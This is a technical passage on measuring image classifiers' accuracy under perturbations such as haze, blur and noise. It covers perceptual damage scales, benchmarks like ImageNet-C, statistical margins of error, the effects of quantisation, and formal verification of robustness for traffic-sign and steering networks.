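Frost on a lens has no measure equivalent to visibility in metres. The same setting can also affect different pictures very differently. Hu and colleagues use brightness as their example. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a program adds 0.3 to every pixel, up to a maximum of 1. In a bright picture, a sign's digits at 0.75 and its background at 0.95 both become 1, and the digits vanish. In a dark picture, digits at 0.05 and a background at 0.25 become 0.35 and 0.55, so no detail is lost and the sign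 is probably easier to read.

Hu and colleagues therefore measure the effect on each picture instead of the setting. Their scale, *visual change* or Δv, compares the altered picture with the original using two existing measures of image quality:

- Visual signal-to-noise ratio (VSNR) checks whether people could see the change at all. It is infinite if they couldn't.
- Visual information fidelity (VIF) estimates how much of the information that a person could get from the original is still there. It is 1 for an unchanged picture, close to 0 for a ruined one, and above 1 if the change improved the picture.

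Δv is 0 if VSNR is infinite or VIF is above 1. Otherwise, Δv = 1 − VIF. The same increase in brightness could therefore give the dark picture a Δv of 0, even though it gives the bright picture a high Δv.

VIF splits both pictures into layers of coarser and finer detail. In each layer, it models the damage as a weakening of the original signal plus random noise, and adds a little more noise to represent the limits of human sight. Then it compares how much information gets through with and without the damage. *Assessing Visually-Continuous Corruption Robustness of Neural Networks Relative to Human Performance* (Shen, Hu and colleagues, 2024) dropped VSNR and used VIF alone. In its example of frost on a photograph, a trace has a Δv of 0.005, and two heavier coatings have 0.71 and 0.96.

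The scale only suits perturbations that look like weakened detail plus noise, such as blur and changes in brightness or contrast. It doesn't suit rotation or other changes of shape.

Equal Δv also doesn't mean equal difficulty, so an engineer shouldn't assume that haze and blur are equally hard at a Δv of 0.6. Hu and colleagues showed people altered photographs for a fifth of a second each and asked whether they contained a car. People began to make significantly more mistakes at a Δv of 0.48 when the colours were scrambled, but only at 0.98 when the photographs were blurred. Machines are inconsistent too. Vinaykumar and Kamasani used smoke and dust settings that left almost the same contrast, yet one person detector found 39% of people under one and 6% under the other.

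### What changes when the scale changes

An engineer can plot a classifier's accuracy in haze against ε, visibility in metres, or Δv. The choice affects the curve's shape and can affect which classifier seems best.

If classifiers A and B again view signs at 50 m, and the ODD allows visibility from 2,000 m down to 200 m, the fog's strength ranges from 0.07 to 0.53. Averaged evenly over those strengths, A scores 80% and B scores 82%. Averaged evenly over the metres of visibility, A scores 88.0% and B scores 87.3%. The ranking reverses because most visibilities between 200 and 2,000 m mean fairly clear air, so averaging over metres gives more weight to the conditions in which A is better.

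The two graphs still show the same classifier ahead in any particular fog. At a given visibility, every test picture has the same ε, so switching scales only moves the points of both curves sideways. The crossing point moves from ε = 0.2 to a visibility of 670 m, and both classifiers still score 86% there.

The area under a curve is equivalent to an even average, so it depends on the scale in the same way. Someone who ranks classifiers by area is assuming, without noticing, that the weather produces every strength on the chosen scale equally often. An average weighted by the operating profile doesn't depend on the scale, as long as the engineer converts the profile along with the curve. If 1% of readings fall between 150 m and 300 m, then 1% fall between strengths 0.39 and 0.63, and the expected accuracy is the same on both scales.

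Preset test levels can also affect how much each strength of perturbation counts towards the score. Shen and colleagues divided the Δv scale into 40 bands and treated a band as covered if it contained at least 20 pictures. The ImageNet-C benchmark, which has five levels for each corruption, covered 56% of the bands for Gaussian blur and 33% for motion blur. Picking settings at random from the full range covered 97% for both. For Gaussian noise, the benchmark has almost no pictures with a Δv below 0.5, so mild noise hardly counts towards the score. One network, SIN, scored higher than another, SIN_IN_IN, on the benchmark's noisy pictures, but lower when Shen and colleagues averaged evenly over Δv.

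Even random settings can leave part of the Δv scale uncovered. For shot noise (the grain in a picture taken with too little light), they covered only 59% of it, because the amount of noise grows exponentially with the setting, so few random settings have a mild effect.

Unlike the other scales, Δv has a different relation to ε for every picture, so switching to it does more than shift points sideways. In an invented test set of two pictures, P and Q, Δv is half of ε for P and twice ε for Q. The figures are *failure thresholds*, the points at which each classifier starts to get each picture wrong.

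| | P fails at ε | Q fails at ε | P fails at Δv | Q fails at Δv |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier A | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| Classifier B | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.15 | 0.6 |

At ε = 0.25, B gets both pictures right and A gets one. At ε = 0.5, A gets one right and B gets neither. B is therefore better when the perturbation is mild, and A is better when it is strong. Measuring strength by Δv reverses this order. At Δv = 0.2, A gets both right and B gets one, and at Δv = 0.5, B gets one right and A gets neither. A still does better on P and B on Q, but the two scales assign equal strength to different pairs of perturbed versions of P and Q.

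ε is usually the better scale for choosing a classifier, because the density of fog doesn't depend on the picture, and the records describe that density. A profile in terms of Δv would require a clean copy of each degraded picture, which a camera on the road can't supply. Δv is more useful for checking that a test set includes mild, medium and severe damage, and for comparing a classifier with people.

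### Two perturbations at once

Dai and Berleant (2021), in *Benchmarking Robustness of Deep Learning Classifiers Using Two-Factor Perturbation*, argue that testing one effect at a time isn't enough, because a drone's camera may shake in fog and a faded traffic sign may also be dirty and tilted. They altered small photographs with pairs of effects (two kinds of noise, or noise and rotation) at several strengths to produce 68 test sets, in addition to a clean one.

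With two perturbations, accuracy depends on two strengths, ε₁ and ε₂, so its graph is a surface. The edge where ε₂ = 0 is the curve for the first perturbation alone, and the edge where ε₁ = 0 is the curve for the second. These edges don't determine the accuracy when both perturbations are present. Haze and darkness might each lower a classifier's accuracy by 5 points, but together lower it by 10 or 40. Two classifiers' surfaces typically cross along a line, not at a point as curves do.

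Among the networks that Dai and Berleant trained only on clean pictures, AlexNet scored 92.1% on the clean set and ResNet50 scored 91.2%. Over all 69 sets, ResNet50 averaged 88.6% and AlexNet 85.3%. The clean set had only 500 pictures, so AlexNet's lead on it amounts to about five pictures and could be due to chance. These are old networks, and the average weights every combination equally, however likely it is.

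Dai and Berleant applied each pair in both orders, since the order can change the picture. For example, white haze of strength 0.4 raises a pixel of 0.2 to 0.52, and DeepCert's contrast change of strength 0.4 then raises it to 0.53. If the contrast change comes first, it lowers the pixel to 0, and the haze then raises it to 0.4. The order makes no difference for some pairs, such as uniform haze and blur, because blur is an average and haze applies the same formula to every pixel.

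The sensible order for applying the perturbations is the order in which they affect light entering a camera: haze from the air, then blur from the lens, then noise from the electronics. If the noise were applied before the blur, the blur would smooth it away and make the test too easy.

The main drawback of testing perturbations in combination is the number of runs through the test set. With eleven strengths each, one perturbation needs 11 runs, two need 121, and three need 1,331. The operating profile can reduce this number, because many combinations rarely occur. If strong motion blur happens only at speed and vehicles slow down in thick fog, the combination of strong blur and thick fog can be tested at fewer points.

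Sometimes two effects have the same cause and increase together. Heavier rain, for example, puts more drops on the lens and weakens contrast. The engineer can then pick a typical pair of strengths for each of light, moderate and heavy rain, draw a path through these pairs across the surface, and measure accuracy only along that path. The result is again an ordinary curve, showing accuracy against rainfall in millimetres per hour.

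## Measuring the curve

Once a perturbation has a formula, an engineer can measure how much it lowers each candidate classifier's accuracy. The engineer can test every image at the same set of strengths, or search for the strength at which the classifier starts to misclassify each image.

### Testing at a grid of strengths

1. Choose the strengths, for example 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1.
2. Apply the perturbation to every test image at one of these strengths.
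3. Run the classifier on the altered images and record whether it got each one right.
4. Divide the number of right answers by the number of images. This gives one point on the curve.
5. Repeat for the other strengths and join the points.

DeepCert's speed-sign test set has 4,110 images, so testing eleven strengths takes 45,210 classifications for each candidate and perturbation. The engineer should keep a record of whether each classification was correct, because the accuracies alone are enough to draw the curve but not to calculate all of its margins of error.

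A grid gives no information about accuracy between its points, which matters if accuracy falls suddenly. *Same Compression Principle, Different Geometry* (Caglar, Mediano and Lin, 2026) compared people with 18 vision networks under 12 kinds of image damage, and used the pattern of confusions between labels to estimate how abruptly each system's performance falls. By this estimate, most families of network were more abrupt than people, though vision transformers were not. Under noise, systems with higher estimates did lose accuracy more suddenly, but under perturbations that change a picture's structure, they lost it more gradually. An engineer therefore can't know in advance how fine the grid needs to be. A simple remedy is to start with a coarse grid and add an intermediate strength wherever accuracy drops by more than, say, 5 percentage points between neighbours.

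### Searching for each image's failure threshold

DeepCert uses a binary search, which works like this for each image:

1. Classify the unaltered image. If the answer is wrong, record a failure threshold of 0 and stop.
2. Otherwise, set a lower limit of 0 and an upper limit of 1.
3. Test the strength halfway between the limits. If the answer is right, this strength becomes the new lower limit. If it is wrong, it becomes the new upper limit.
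4. Repeat step 3 until the limits are less than 0.002 apart.

Each test halves the interval, so nine tests are enough (1/2⁹ is about 0.00195). Suppose an image's threshold is 0.3. The search tests 0.5 (wrong), 0.25 (right), 0.375 (wrong), 0.3125 (wrong) and so on. After nine tests, the limits are 0.2988 and 0.3008.

Accuracy at strength ε is the share of images whose threshold is above ε. If five images have thresholds of 0, 0.2, 0.3, 0.6 and 0.9, accuracy is 60% at strength 0.25 and 40% at strength 0.5.

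The search needs at most ten classifications per image, or 41,100 for the speed signs, slightly fewer than the eleven-point grid. A grid with steps of 0.002 would need 501 strengths.

The search Paterson and colleagues describe never tests strength 1. An image that the classifier gets right at every tested strength therefore ends up with a threshold just below 1, so the curve drops to zero at strength 1 even if the classifier is still correct there. Adding one test per image at strength 1 fixes this.

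Some perturbations, such as noise or raindrops, are partly random. If the program draws a new random pattern for every test, an image near its threshold may by chance be classified correctly at one strength and incorrectly at a slightly lower one. The engineer should fix one random pattern per image, change only its strength, and use the same pattern for every candidate.

The search and the grid give the same curve only if an image, once misclassified, stays misclassified at every higher strength. Suppose a classifier gets an image wrong between strengths 0.2 and 0.3, gets it right again above that, and gets it wrong at every strength from 0.7 up. The search tests 0.5 first, where the classifier is right, and then tests only higher strengths. It returns 0.7, so it counts the image as right between 0.2 and 0.3 and overstates accuracy there. If the early failure lies between 0.45 and 0.55 instead,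 the search returns 0.45, so it counts the image as wrong at 0.6, where the classifier gets it right, and understates accuracy there.

*CNS-Bench* (Dünkel, Jesslen and colleagues, 2025) defines an image's failure point as the lowest strength at which the classifier gets it wrong. A curve built from these points shows the share of images that haven't failed yet, so it can never lie above the grid's curve. Paterson's group found an image that fails, recovers and fails again, so a coarse grid is worth running alongside the search. A clear gap between the two curves means that some images recover.

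### Where the curve ends

Full haze turns every image into the same solid colour, so a network gives them all the same label, and its accuracy equals that label's share of the test set. For the two best speed-sign networks, that label was class 1. If the classes are numbered from 0 in the order of Paterson and colleagues' table, class 1 is the 50 km/h sign, which accounts for 750 of the 4,110 test images, so both curves should end at 18%.

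This figure does not reflect the network's skill. A network that answered "120" to a blank picture would end at 11%, because the test set has only 450 of those signs. The 7-point difference comes only from how many pictures of each sign the test set contains, so an engineer should ignore any ranking of candidates near the end of the haze scale.

Benchmarks end the curve at different points. *SwordBench* (2026) leaves out the strongest of ImageNet-C's five levels because the damage often hides the object. *LAION-C* (2025) sets its strongest level where either people or a standard network does no better than chance. For a safety-critical choice, the limit of the operational design domain (ODD) is a more useful end point. The engineer can measure up to that limit and a little beyond, in case the system sometimes operates in slightly worse conditions.

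### One curve for each class

Splitting the results by label gives a separate curve for each class. Paterson and colleagues found that as haze increased, accuracy hardly fell for class 1 but fell for the other classes. Both networks output class 1 when haze completely obscures the image, so the nearly flat curve for that class is not good evidence of robustness.

The two networks, 3A and 3B, were also weak on different classes. Network 3A had the higher clean accuracy and was more accurate in haze on class 3 (70 km/h), but 3B was more accurate in haze on class 0 (30 km/h, by the same numbering). A little haze was enough to make 3B misclassify some class 3 images that 3A still classified correctly. Paterson and colleagues suggest checking whether such images share a feature, which might point to a fix or to a need for more training images.

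Class curves also let the engineer correct for an unrepresentative mix of signs in the test set. Suppose that at a given haze level a classifier gets 95% of 50 km/h signs right and 70% of 120 km/h signs. A test set with equal numbers of both gives an accuracy of 82.5%. For a city van that meets nine 50 km/h signs for every 120 km/h sign, accuracy is 92.5%.

### Margins of error

A test set is a sample, and another sample would give a slightly different curve. If a classifier has accuracy p on n independent images, the standard error is √(p(1 − p)/n), and about 95% of samples give an accuracy within 1.96 standard errors of the true value. For 90% accuracy on 450 images, the number available for three of the speed-sign classes, the margin is ±2.8 percentage points. On all 4,110 images, it is ±0.9 points. The margin is widest at 50% accuracy, where it is ±4.6 points for 450 images and ±1.5 points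 for 4,110.

Networks 3A and 3B scored 0.988 and 0.984 on clean images. Treated as independent samples, these scores have standard errors of about 0.0017 and 0.0020, so the standard error of their difference is about 0.0026. Network 3A's lead of 0.004 is only about 1.5 times that and could easily be due to chance.

However, both networks classified the same images, and a paired test can use that information. It ignores the images that both got right or both got wrong and looks only at those on which they disagree. If the networks are equally good, each should win about half of the disagreements, like a fair coin. (This is McNemar's test.)

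The two scores correspond to about 49 errors for 3A and 66 for 3B. If 3A and 3B shared no errors, they would disagree on 115 images, with 3A right on 66 and 3B right on 49. A fair coin tossed 115 times gives a split at least that uneven about 14% of the time. If they shared 45 errors, they would disagree on 25 images, with 3A right on 21 and 3B right on 4. A fair coin tossed 25 times gives a split at least that uneven about 0.1% of the time. The same two accuracies can therefore be weak or strong evidence of a difference between 3A and 3B, depending on how many errors they share.

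Papers often compare error bars by eye instead, and the result depends on which bars they draw. Dünkel and colleagues treat two classifiers as tied if their bars of one standard error overlap. With independent samples and bars of equal length, the bars of two equally good classifiers would fail to overlap about 16% of the time. Shen and colleagues use 83% confidence bands, for which the figure is about 5%, the usual threshold for statistical significance. With 95% bars it is about 0.6%, so overlapping 95% bars don't show that two classifiers are equally good. 3A and 3B would count as different under the one-standard-error rule but tied under the 83% rule.

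For a whole curve, the most convenient method is the *bootstrap*, which imitates drawing new test sets:

1. Draw 4,110 images at random from the 4,110 in the test set, putting each one back after drawing it, so that some appear several times and others not at all.
2. Calculate the whole curve for this sample, using the stored results.
3. Repeat 1,000 times.
4. At each strength, mark the range that contains the middle 95% of the accuracies.

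Resampling doesn't require running the classifier again. To compare two classifiers, the engineer uses the same resampled images for both, subtracts one curve from the other each time, and draws the band around the difference. The engineer needs to resample images rather than individual results, because an image that is hard at strength 0.3 is usually hard at 0.4 too. Each band applies to one strength at a time. With eleven strengths and seven classes there are 77 comparisons, so a few will probably look significant by chance.

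Small errors in measured accuracy can produce large errors in the crossing point. In the invented example from earlier, classifier A starts 4 points ahead of B, and its lead shrinks by 2 points for every 0.1 of haze. If the measured lead is off by 1 point, the crossing point moves from a haze of 0.2 to 0.15 or 0.25. For a sign 50 m away, the crossing point could then be at any visibility from about 520 m to 920 m.

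Evaluators can plan the size of the test set in advance. LAION-C has 273 images in each of 16 classes, or 4,368 in all, enough to make a 3% difference between two models statistically significant.

### Thirty pictures of one sign

All these calculations assume that the images are independent. According to *gtsrb dataset*, the official page for the German traffic-sign images that DeepCert uses, the training images come in tracks of 30, and each track shows a single physical sign. Every class in DeepCert's test set has a multiple of 30 images. This suggests, though it doesn't prove, that the 4,110 test images show only 137 signs.

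Thirty pictures of one sign provide less information about accuracy than single pictures of thirty different signs. If a sign is faded or partly hidden by a branch, the classifier may get every picture in its track wrong. In the extreme case where the classifier gets each track entirely right or entirely wrong, the effective sample size is 137, and the margin at 90% accuracy grows from ±0.9 points to ±5.0. A class with 450 images would have only 15 signs and a margin of about ±15 points. The true margins are probably between these and the ones calculated by treating every image as independent.

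The bootstrap can account for this if the engineer draws whole signs instead of single pictures and includes all 30 pictures each time a sign is drawn. Anyone collecting a new test set should photograph more signs before taking more pictures of each one. Each track should also be kept entirely in the training set or entirely in the test set. Otherwise the classifier will be trained on near-copies of the test pictures, and its measured clean accuracy will be too high.

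### ImageNet-C and its five levels

*Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) introduced ImageNet-C, which did much to popularise measuring accuracy at several levels of image damage. ImageNet-C applies 15 kinds of damage to the validation pictures of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The damage falls into four groups: noise, blur, weather and digital effects such as JPEG compression. Each kind has five fixed levels of severity, so every picture has 75 damaged versions.

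They scored a classifier on each kind of damage by its *corruption error*:

corruption error = 100 × (sum of its error rates over the five levels) ÷ (the same sum for AlexNet)

Some kinds of damage are much harder than others, so a network's error rate on each kind is divided by that of AlexNet, an older network. The mean corruption error is the average of these ratios over all 15 kinds, written as a percentage. ResNet-50 scored 76.7, so its error rates were on average about 77% of AlexNet's. SqueezeNet made fewer errors than AlexNet on clean pictures (41.8% against 43.5%) but did worse on damaged ones, with a mean corruption error of 104.4.

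Hendrycks and Dietterich also calculated a relative version, which subtracts the clean error rate from every term to measure only the rise in errors. They found negligible change in this measure between AlexNet and ResNet. The newer networks did better on damaged pictures mainly because they were better on all pictures. The relative score can mislead if used alone, because a poor classifier whose accuracy barely falls gets a good score.

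Adding up the error rates at the five levels discards the shape of the curve. For example, a classifier with error rates of 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50% has the same corruption error as one with 26, 28, 30, 32 and 34%, although the first is much better in light fog and much worse in thick fog. An engineer can recover the shape by plotting the five error rates, though five points make a coarse curve and the levels don't correspond to metres of visibility.

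Hendrycks and Dietterich also asked researchers not to train networks on the kinds of damage used in the benchmark, and to state clearly if they did. An engineer choosing between classifiers can face the same problem. If a supplier trained one classifier on haze made with the engineer's formula, its curve for that haze may be much better than its curve for real fog.

### Covering the whole range of damage

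Shen and colleagues set out to replace the five levels with a continuous curve. Their scale is visual change (Δv), much of which ImageNet-C leaves uncovered, as described earlier. Their procedure runs as follows:

1. Pick a random picture and a random setting for the perturbation.
2. Alter the picture, calculate its Δv, and place it in one of 40 equal bands from 0 to 1.
3. Run the classifier and record whether it is right.
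4. After 50,000 pictures, calculate the accuracy in each band that contains enough of them.
5. Fit a smooth curve, called a monotonic spline, through these accuracies.

The spline can't rise as Δv increases. This constraint removes much of the random scatter between bands, but would also smooth away a real recovery in accuracy. The spline starts at the clean accuracy, which helps to fill any gap among the mildest perturbations. The final score is the area under the curve, which counts every level of Δv equally. Shen and colleagues note that other weightings are possible, such as one that gives more weight to heavy snow for a system used in the Arctic.

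Covering the whole range changed some comparisons among the 21 networks. The two SIN networks swapped places under Gaussian noise. Two versions of the NoisyMix network were almost equal on ImageNet-C's noisy pictures, but the newer version scored higher on the full range.

They drew a second curve showing *prediction consistency*, the share of pictures that get the same label before and after the damage. Engineers can calculate it without correct labels, so they can use unlabelled pictures from a pilot camera. Consistency can rank networks differently from accuracy. Under Gaussian noise, a vision transformer was more accurate than an adversarially trained network but less consistent. Consistency can't replace accuracy, because a classifier that keeps giving the same wrong answer is perfectly consistent.

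To compare the networks with people, Shen and colleagues recruited 7,718 participants online. Each person saw a picture for a fifth of a second and chose one of 16 categories. The experiment covered 14 kinds of damage and produced about 70,000 answers for damaged pictures and 50,000 for originals. No network matched human accuracy over the whole range, and the gap was largest for blur. The best three networks beat people under very heavy Gaussian noise, where Δv was above 0.85. People would probably do better with a longer look, so the experiment doesn't show that a careful observer couldn't recognize those pictures.

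The human results could also make testing cheaper. People's curves were statistically indistinguishable across four kinds of noise, and across five kinds of blur, so one set of human answers can serve for each group. The networks reacted differently to different kinds of noise, so an engineer shouldn't use a network's curve for one kind in place of its curve for another, even if the pictures look the same.

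Shen and colleagues then trained two of the networks further on about 12,000 pictures with random amounts of damage. For a standard ResNet-50, average accuracy over the full range of glass blur (as if seen through frosted glass) rose from 47% to 65%. The training and test pictures had the same kind of damage, so the result doesn't show how much the network would improve in other conditions.

### Newer benchmarks

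Some recent benchmarks use generated pictures. Dünkel and colleagues used an image generator that could vary the strength of each effect, such as snow, rain, fog or dust, and tested more than 40 classifiers on 192,168 pictures. Failures built up gradually as snow increased, but many occurred at about the same setting as a cartoon style grew stronger. The ranking of classifiers also changed with the strength of some effects. One vision transformer led when pictures looked slightly like paintings, but fell behind when the effect was strong.

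Generated snow can cover the ground and settle on objects, which a simple formula can't reproduce, but the generator may also change the object itself. Dünkel and colleagues filter out pictures that no longer show the right object, and human viewers who checked the remaining pictures found that about 1% were still wrong. The control's settings have no physical unit, so an engineer can't convert them to visibility in metres.

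Other benchmarks combine several effects of damage into one score. In *BRUCE*, Rehman and Shafique (2026) tested models that answer science questions about pictures. Their score combines the loss of accuracy with changes in confidence, in the variety of answers and in the types of mistake. They found that high clean accuracy doesn't reliably predict robustness. A combined score may help diagnose a model, but the engineer still needs the accuracy at each strength of damage to apply an operating profile.

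No public benchmark can replace a test on the images the system will actually classify, partly because robustness can depend on image size. *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Surface Variations* (2018), a forerunner of the ImageNet-C paper, reports that results on 32-by-32-pixel images did not predict robustness on larger ones. DeepCert's speed-sign images are 32 by 32 pixels, so its curves may not apply to a system that classifies larger images.

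### Testing the compressed network

The network installed in a vehicle often differs from the one its developers tested. To save memory and power, engineers may store its weights with fewer bits, which is called *quantisation*. A typical network uses 32 bits for each weight, and a quantised one may use 8 or 4. Quantisation often reduces clean accuracy only slightly, but it can reduce accuracy under a perturbation by more.

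*Recti-Q* (Yaghoubi Araghi, Pilevar and Lin, 2026) compared image classifiers before and after 4-bit quantisation. Quantisation lowered a small vision transformer's accuracy on clean pictures by 0.9 points, from 79.9% to 78.9%. The loss was 5.6 points under ImageNet-C's strongest contrast change, from 39.5% to 33.8%, and 4.3 points under its strongest Gaussian noise. The loss grew as the corruption became more severe. ResNet-50 lost only 0.15 points under one kind of noise, but its file shrank by just 7%, so quantisation probably left most of the network unchanged.

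Compression can also appear to improve robustness. In *Evaluating the Impact of Compression Techniques on the Robustness of CNNs*, Da Silva, Pereira and colleagues (2025) compressed each of three image classifiers in 15 ways and compared the results with the original network, whose corruption error they set at 100. On one set of small pictures, 31 of the 45 compressed networks scored 100 or lower. The scores for ResNet-50 ranged from 76.7 to 201.7. Clean accuracy also changed, with the original at 88%, the best version at 93% and the worst at 63%. Many of the methods involved further training, which may explain some of the improvement.

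The most detailed recent evidence comes from systems that count people in crowds, which are not classifiers. *CrowdCC* (Hasan and Peng, 2026) tested 26 of these networks on four sets of pictures, with 23 kinds of damage at three levels each. It ran every network at 32-bit, 16-bit and 8-bit precision and measured the percentage increase in counting error caused by the damage. Switching from 32 to 16 bits typically changed that increase by 0.04 percentage points, and switching to 8 bits changed it by 1.91. The 8-bit change had no consistent direction, making the increase smaller in 60 of 104 comparisons and larger in 44. Tossing a fair coin 104 times would give a split at least this uneven about 14% of the time.

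The choice of network can depend on these changes. On one set of pictures, CCTrans-Full had the lowest average error on damaged pictures at 32 bits, 63.8 people per picture, just ahead of STEERER-HRNet at 64.0. At 8 bits, CCTrans-Full's error rose to 67.8, while STEERER-HRNet's was 63.9. An engineer who compared the 32-bit versions and then compressed the more accurate one would have ended up with the worse of the two 8-bit networks.

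Engineers should therefore compress every candidate before measuring its curves, using the same settings and software as in the final product. Compression isn't always worthwhile, since the 8-bit version was slower than the 16-bit one in 17 of Hasan and Peng's 104 speed tests. They measured speed on a small computer of the kind that might sit beside a camera, but errors on a data-centre processor. For a safety-critical system, it would be sensible to run at least part of the accuracy test on the device itself and check that it gives the same answers.

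## Proving accuracy between the tested strengths

A classifier could fail at a strength between two tested ones, however closely spaced the tests are. Formal verification covers the strengths in between. A program analyses the network's equations and either proves that the answer stays right at every strength up to some limit, or finds a strength at which it is wrong.

### Haze as a set of equations

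For DeepCert, Paterson and colleagues used Marabou, a solver that looks for values satisfying a set of equations and inequalities about a neural network. To check one picture in haze of any strength up to a limit p, they gave Marabou four conditions:

1. The label scores are the ones that the network computes from the hazy picture.
2. The haze strength ε is at least 0 and at most p.
3. Every pixel of the hazy picture follows the haze formula, with the same ε throughout.
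4. At least one wrong label scores at least as high as the right one.

The first three conditions describe every hazy version of the picture within the limit, and the fourth requires a wrong label to score at least as high as the right one. Any solution therefore gives a strength at which this happens, and the engineer can use it to produce the misclassified picture. If there is no solution, the right label has the highest score at every strength from 0 to p, which is what the engineer wanted to prove.

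Marabou can't try every strength because there are infinitely many, so it relies on the network's simple structure. Many networks are built from ReLUs, units that pass on a positive number unchanged and replace a negative one with 0. Each ReLU is either on or off, and in each state it follows a linear equation. The haze condition is also linear in ε.

Here is an invented example with a single pixel of value 0.2. White haze turns it into x = 0.2 + 0.8ε. The network has one ReLU, h = max(0, x − 0.5). The right label always scores 0.4, and the wrong label scores 2h. To prove that the answer stays right up to a haze of 0.5, the solver checks two cases:

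- If the ReLU is off, the wrong label scores 0, which is less than 0.4.
- If the ReLU is on, the wrong label scores 2(x − 0.5). This reaches 0.4 only when x is 0.7, at a haze of 0.625, which is over the limit.

Neither case has a solution, so the proof is complete. With a limit of 0.7, the second case would have solutions, such as ε = 0.65.

A network with 100 ReLUs has more than 10³⁰ combinations of on and off. Solvers rule out most of them in large groups, for example by showing that a certain ReLU is on at every strength in the range. But solving time can still grow very quickly with network size.

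To find an image's failure threshold, the engineer repeats the query with different limits, using the same binary search as in testing. Here the search can't miss an early failure, because each query covers every strength from 0 to p. Like the earlier curve of first failures, a curve drawn from these thresholds can lie below the ordinary accuracy curve. If the solver runs out of time on some images, the engineer can count them as failures. The result is then a safe underestimate, like the "certified robust accuracy" that *Lipschitz Thinking* (2026) describes as a lower bound on robust accuracy.

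### Thirty signs and one truck

Paterson's group ran these proofs on their two smallest speed-sign networks, 1A and 1B, whose clean accuracy was 81.6% and 84.7%. They used 30 correctly classified images of one type of sign, and for all 30 the proof gave the same failure threshold as the test. This is reassuring but limited evidence. If the two methods disagreed on 10% of all images, a random sample of 30 would still show no disagreement about 4% of the time.

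They also used Marabou to find how much arbitrary pixel change each network could tolerate. For sample 114, both networks tolerated a change of 0.002, but 1A tolerated haze up to 0.451 and 1B only up to 0.225. By the conversion given earlier (which ignores gamma encoding), haze reaches these strengths for a sign 50 m away when visibility is about 250 m and 590 m, respectively. A pixel change of 0.002 is only half a step on the 255-step scale of an ordinary image file, which is too small for the file to store.

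The second trial used CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories, and here one proof did disagree with the test. Sample 14 is a picture of a truck, which network 4A labelled as follows:

| Haze strengths checked | Answer |
|---|---|
| 0.002 to 0.05 | Truck |
| 0.0723 to 0.15 | Automobile |
| 0.18 to 0.3 | Truck |
| 0.365 | Bird |

The published table has 0.03 where the order of the rows suggests 0.3. Marabou found a failure at 0.0723, while testing found only the one at 0.365. The binary search must have found a wrong answer at 0.5 and a right one at 0.25, after which it never tested below 0.25.

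A plain grid would have caught this failure because the network was wrong at 0.1. Sample 14 therefore doesn't show that errors often occur only between the points of a reasonable grid. Network 4A was also a poor classifier, with a clean accuracy of 49%.

### A steering network in fog

*Bound propagation* is faster than exact solving. It calculates a range of possible values for each unit, layer by layer. In the one-pixel example, haze from 0 to 0.5 puts the pixel between 0.2 and 0.6. The ReLU's value is then between 0 and 0.1, and the wrong label scores at most 0.2. This is below 0.4, so the proof is complete without splitting into cases. The range includes every value that can occur, but it may also include values that can't, so the network may not fail even if the range includes a wrong answer. Dividing the strengths into shorter intervals and bounding each one separately narrows the ranges.

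In *Testing Between the Test Cases*, Ghalan, Rodgers and Asher (2026) applied this method to networks that steer a car in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator. Unlike classifiers, these networks turn a camera picture into a steering angle, so the proof concerns how far fog or darkness can shift that angle. The team trained two networks for a highway and two for an arterial road with tighter bends. For each road, they trained one network on clear conditions only and the other on clear conditions, fog, night and low sun.

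At regular points along the road, they rendered one clear picture and one degraded picture from exactly the same camera position. They then defined every strength in between as a blend:

picture at strength s = clear picture + s × (degraded picture − clear picture)

This is the haze formula with the degraded picture in place of a solid haze colour. The range from 0 to 1 was divided into 16 intervals, and CROWN, a form of bound propagation that encloses each ReLU between two straight lines, bounded the steering in each. With only four intervals, the bound for one case was 7% above the tolerance.

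The tolerance for steering error comes from the width of the lane. A car in the middle has 0.668 m to spare on each side. At 20 miles per hour, a constant steering error of 0.84° uses up that space in 1.85 seconds. Ghalan and colleagues averaged the error along the route, because brief errors in opposite directions cancel out, and divided the average by the tolerance. A result above 1 or below −1 is outside the limit.

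On the highway, the bounds agreed with the driving tests in all six cases with fog, night or low sun. The arterial road produced the most interesting result, for the network trained only in clear conditions:

| Condition | Error at full strength | Worst error at any one strength |
|---|---|---|
| Fog | 0.69 | 1.01, at strength 0.41 |
| Low sun | 0.37 | 1.87, at strength 0.60 |

An engineer who bounded the error only at full strength would have passed this network in both conditions, even though it left its lane on every lap in simulated driving.

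However, that doesn't confirm the calculation, because the laps took place at full strength, where the calculated error was within tolerance. The tolerance test therefore missed whatever went wrong there. Ghalan and colleagues leave driving at the intermediate strengths to later work. The fog result is also very close to the limit. They fitted the figure of 1.85 seconds to their highway tests, and 1.84 would have put the fog error just inside the tolerance. The low-sun result would hold even if that figure changed much more.

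The arterial network trained in all four conditions stayed in its lane on every lap, but the method certified it only for low sun. In fog and at night, no single strength took the error outside the tolerance. However, the proof also covered cases where the strength differed among 133 points along the road, and the worst combinations gave errors of 1.18 and −1.21. Real fog is patchy, so this is reasonable to check, although the worst combination is unlikely to occur in fog. Testing ten strengths at each point would require 10¹³³ combinations, while computing the bound took a few minutes on one graphics processor.

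The car strayed furthest in the low-sun case, reaching the full 0.668 m, even though that case was certified. The bound measures only how far low sun shifts the network's steering from its steering in clear conditions, so it leaves out any error the network also makes in clear conditions.

A sign classifier could use the same kind of blend, if someone photographs signs from a fixed camera in clear air and in fog. The blend works best on pictures cropped tightly around the sign. In fog with a visibility of 100 m, the haze strength is 0.45 for a sign 20 m away and 0.95 for background 100 m away. Blending the foggy and clear pictures equally reduces these to about 0.23 and 0.48. Real fog that gave 0.23 at the sign would give about 0.72 at the background, so the blend leaves the background much too clear.

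### Perturbations that don't follow a straight line

Haze is easy for a solver to handle because each pixel value changes linearly with ε. Accounting for gamma encoding makes the haze more realistic, but the change is then nonlinear and harder to verify. Gaussian blur is also harder to verify, because its weights don't change linearly with its width. One workaround is to blend a sharp picture with a blurred copy, although a half-strength blend looks more like a double exposure than a slightly blurred picture.

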